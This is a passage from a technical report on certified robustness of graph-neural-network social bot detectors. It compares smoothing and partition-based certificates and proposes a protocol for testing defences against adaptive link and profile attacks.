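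$$\Delta = 1-\big[1-(1-p_d)(1-p_a)\big]^{\rho}$$

Scholten and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that the attacker decides the outcome of every copy it can influence. With two classes, the verdict is safe if the winning class gets more than $0.5+\Delta$ of the votes.

One setting deletes 31% of links and hides the features of 79.4% of nodes. A single controlled neighbour then influences about 14% of the copies of the graph, so a "bot" verdict needs more than 64% of the votes to be certified as safe. With four controlled neighbours it needs about 96%, and with five even a unanimous verdict can't be certified.

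Four was also the largest number of controlled nodes that the method could certify on Cora-ML when it hid 85% of nodes and deleted no links. This follows from the formula, since $0.85^4$ is 0.52 and $0.85^5$ is 0.44, so five controlled nodes would influence more than half of the copies. Accuracy was 79% at the setting with 31% of links deleted. Scholten and colleagues could tighten the certificates by removing links until every test node's neighbourhood formed a tree, but this lowered accuracy from 79% to 77% at a similar setting.

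To reach 79%, the model also needed the target's own features in every copy, so the certificate does not cover changes to the target itself. That may be acceptable if attackers control only the neighbours, but a bot operator writes the target's profile. The guarantee would therefore cover changes to helper bots' profiles but not the target's copied profile, which may explain much of BoCloak's success.

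### Why added links are harder to certify

Scholten and colleagues' certificates cover links that are already in the graph. An attacker who adds links creates new routes to the target, and the method can account for these only if the defender knows the changed graph.

The same reasoning does give a simple limit for a fixed number of link changes. Suppose an operator adds or removes $B$ links and nothing else changes. In a share $p_d^B$ of the copies, random deletion removes all of those links, so the copies are the same with and without the attack. The operator can therefore influence at most

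$$\Delta = 1-p_d^{\,B}$$

of the copies. If 90% of the votes are for "bot", the verdict is safe as long as $\Delta$ is below 0.4. The table shows how many links the platform would have to delete, and how often a bot with four links would lose all of them.

| Link changes to withstand | Share of links to delete | Copies in which a bot with four links has none left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 13% |
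| 3 | 84% | 51% |
| 5 | 90% | 66% |

At a budget of five, the detector would judge a typical TwiBot-22 bot mostly by its profile. More precise mathematics could reduce the number of deletions but can't remove this problem. If a detector labels an account with no links a bot, and a certificate proves that adding up to five links can't change the label, then the detector must ignore the graph and give the same label to every account with that profile and up to five links, regardless of their neighbours.

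A certificate limited to feasible changes could avoid this. The platform could delete most outgoing follows and most follows from new accounts, since an operator can create these, but keep every follow from an established account. The detector could still use the links that are hardest to fake. Scholten and colleagues suggest varying the deletion rate between links as future work, but not for this purpose. The guarantee would fail for any bot that persuaded an established user to follow it or gained a follow from a hijacked account.

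### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods replace random copies with a fixed division of the graph, so the guarantee doesn't depend on chance. *AGNNCert* (2025) divides the links among a set of smaller graphs, classifies the target in each and takes the majority vote. Each changed link can affect only one vote. With 51 smaller graphs and 31 votes for "bot", an attacker who changes five links can reduce the majority to 26 against 25 but can't overturn it.

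The method can also divide the graph by node. An added node with three links then affects at most one vote instead of three, which would limit helper bots that follow both a target and its neighbours. But when the method divides by link, a bot with only four links has none of them in at least 47 of the 51 smaller graphs, and the detector classifies it there by its profile. *AuditVotes* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which using more of the smaller graphs lets the model tolerate more changes but leaves each graph with fewer links.

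Other certificates cover changes to the training data. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) counts votes among models trained on different parts of the graph. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) claims the first useful guarantees against both false labels and altered links when classifying nodes. These certificates matter to a platform that retrains its detector on its own decisions, but they don't protect a trained detector from evasion.

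*Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) instead calculates the full range of outputs that bounded changes to features can produce. Its experiments cover power grids and the classification of whole graphs. The method could help with small changes to numerical features, but a new follow changes the graph itself.

All of these guarantees concern stability, not accuracy, so a certificate for a bot wrongly classified as human may prove only that the mistake is stable. A platform should therefore measure the share of bots that are both correctly classified and certified. It could also select accounts with uncertified "human" verdicts for further checks, since those verdicts may depend on a few links. But many new users would be uncertified for the same reason, so a missing certificate isn't evidence that an account is a bot.

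### A test for the combined defence

The BoCloak experiments may have changed profiles and links together, and a test of the cloak detector, adversarial training and behaviour signals should avoid this. The table lists the settings to vary.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Changes to the target | Links only; profile only; both |
| Target's links before the attack | 0; 1; 2–3; 4–10; more than 10 |
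| Link changes allowed, including deletions | 1; 3; 5 |
| Chance that a human follows back | None; 1 in 50; 1 in 5 |
| Defence | Complete; without the cloak detector; without adversarial training; without behaviour signals; ordinary GNN |

In the links-only attack, every feature should stay fixed, including follower counts. A second run can then update the counts, as a real platform would, to show how much they matter. Helper bots need their own profiles, which should stay the same when testers compare defences.

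Researchers need to report results separately for accounts with different numbers of links, because an average could hide the fact that a defence works only for well-connected bots. Mujkanovic and colleagues grouped nodes by number of links and sampled 20 targets per group in each of five data splits. If half of the attacks succeed, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 bots and about five with 400. Five groups of 400 would require 2,000 reliably labelled bots, but TwiBot-22 has only 1,000 expert-labelled accounts, including humans, so researchers would need to label more.

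Testers should end the training data at a fixed date, test on accounts that joined later, and keep those accounts out of the training graph. If they have no suitable dated dataset, they can train on one dataset and test on botnets from another, which at least shows whether the defence works on unfamiliar bots.

Defenders should keep some attacks out of training and use them only for testing. A defender who trains on BoCloak could test on the one-helper attack by Wang and colleagues and on ROBCTRL. Yang and colleagues designed ROBCTRL to create bot profiles by making small changes to data from existing accounts, and to learn by trial and error which links to add, so it differs from BoCloak in both profiles and links. The defender should then test the complete defence against an adaptive attack, because attacks designed for other detectors may miss its weaknesses.

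Testers should set each version of the defence to wrongly flag the same share of humans, such as 0.1%, before comparing how many bots each catches. Otherwise a version could appear more robust just because it flags more accounts. Measuring a rate this low takes a large sample, since even 100,000 humans would produce only about 100 false alarms, give or take 20. Testers should report the rate separately for newcomers and for people with many bot followers, since both groups are especially likely to look suspicious. They should also report the share of all bots caught, as well as the flip rate.

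Profile-only attacks don't depend on the link budget or the follow-back rate, so testing each version of the defence takes 19 adaptive attacks, or 95 for all five versions. Testers with less time could start with the links-only attack, with five changes and a follow-back rate of one in fifty.

When testers remove one component, they need to set the threshold again and design a new attack, because the old attack may waste changes on evading a check that is no longer there. If the system catches almost as many bots without the cloak detector, the cloak detector is mostly finding bots that the GNN already catches. The platform could then drop it and lower the GNN's threshold until the false-positive rate returned to 0.1%.
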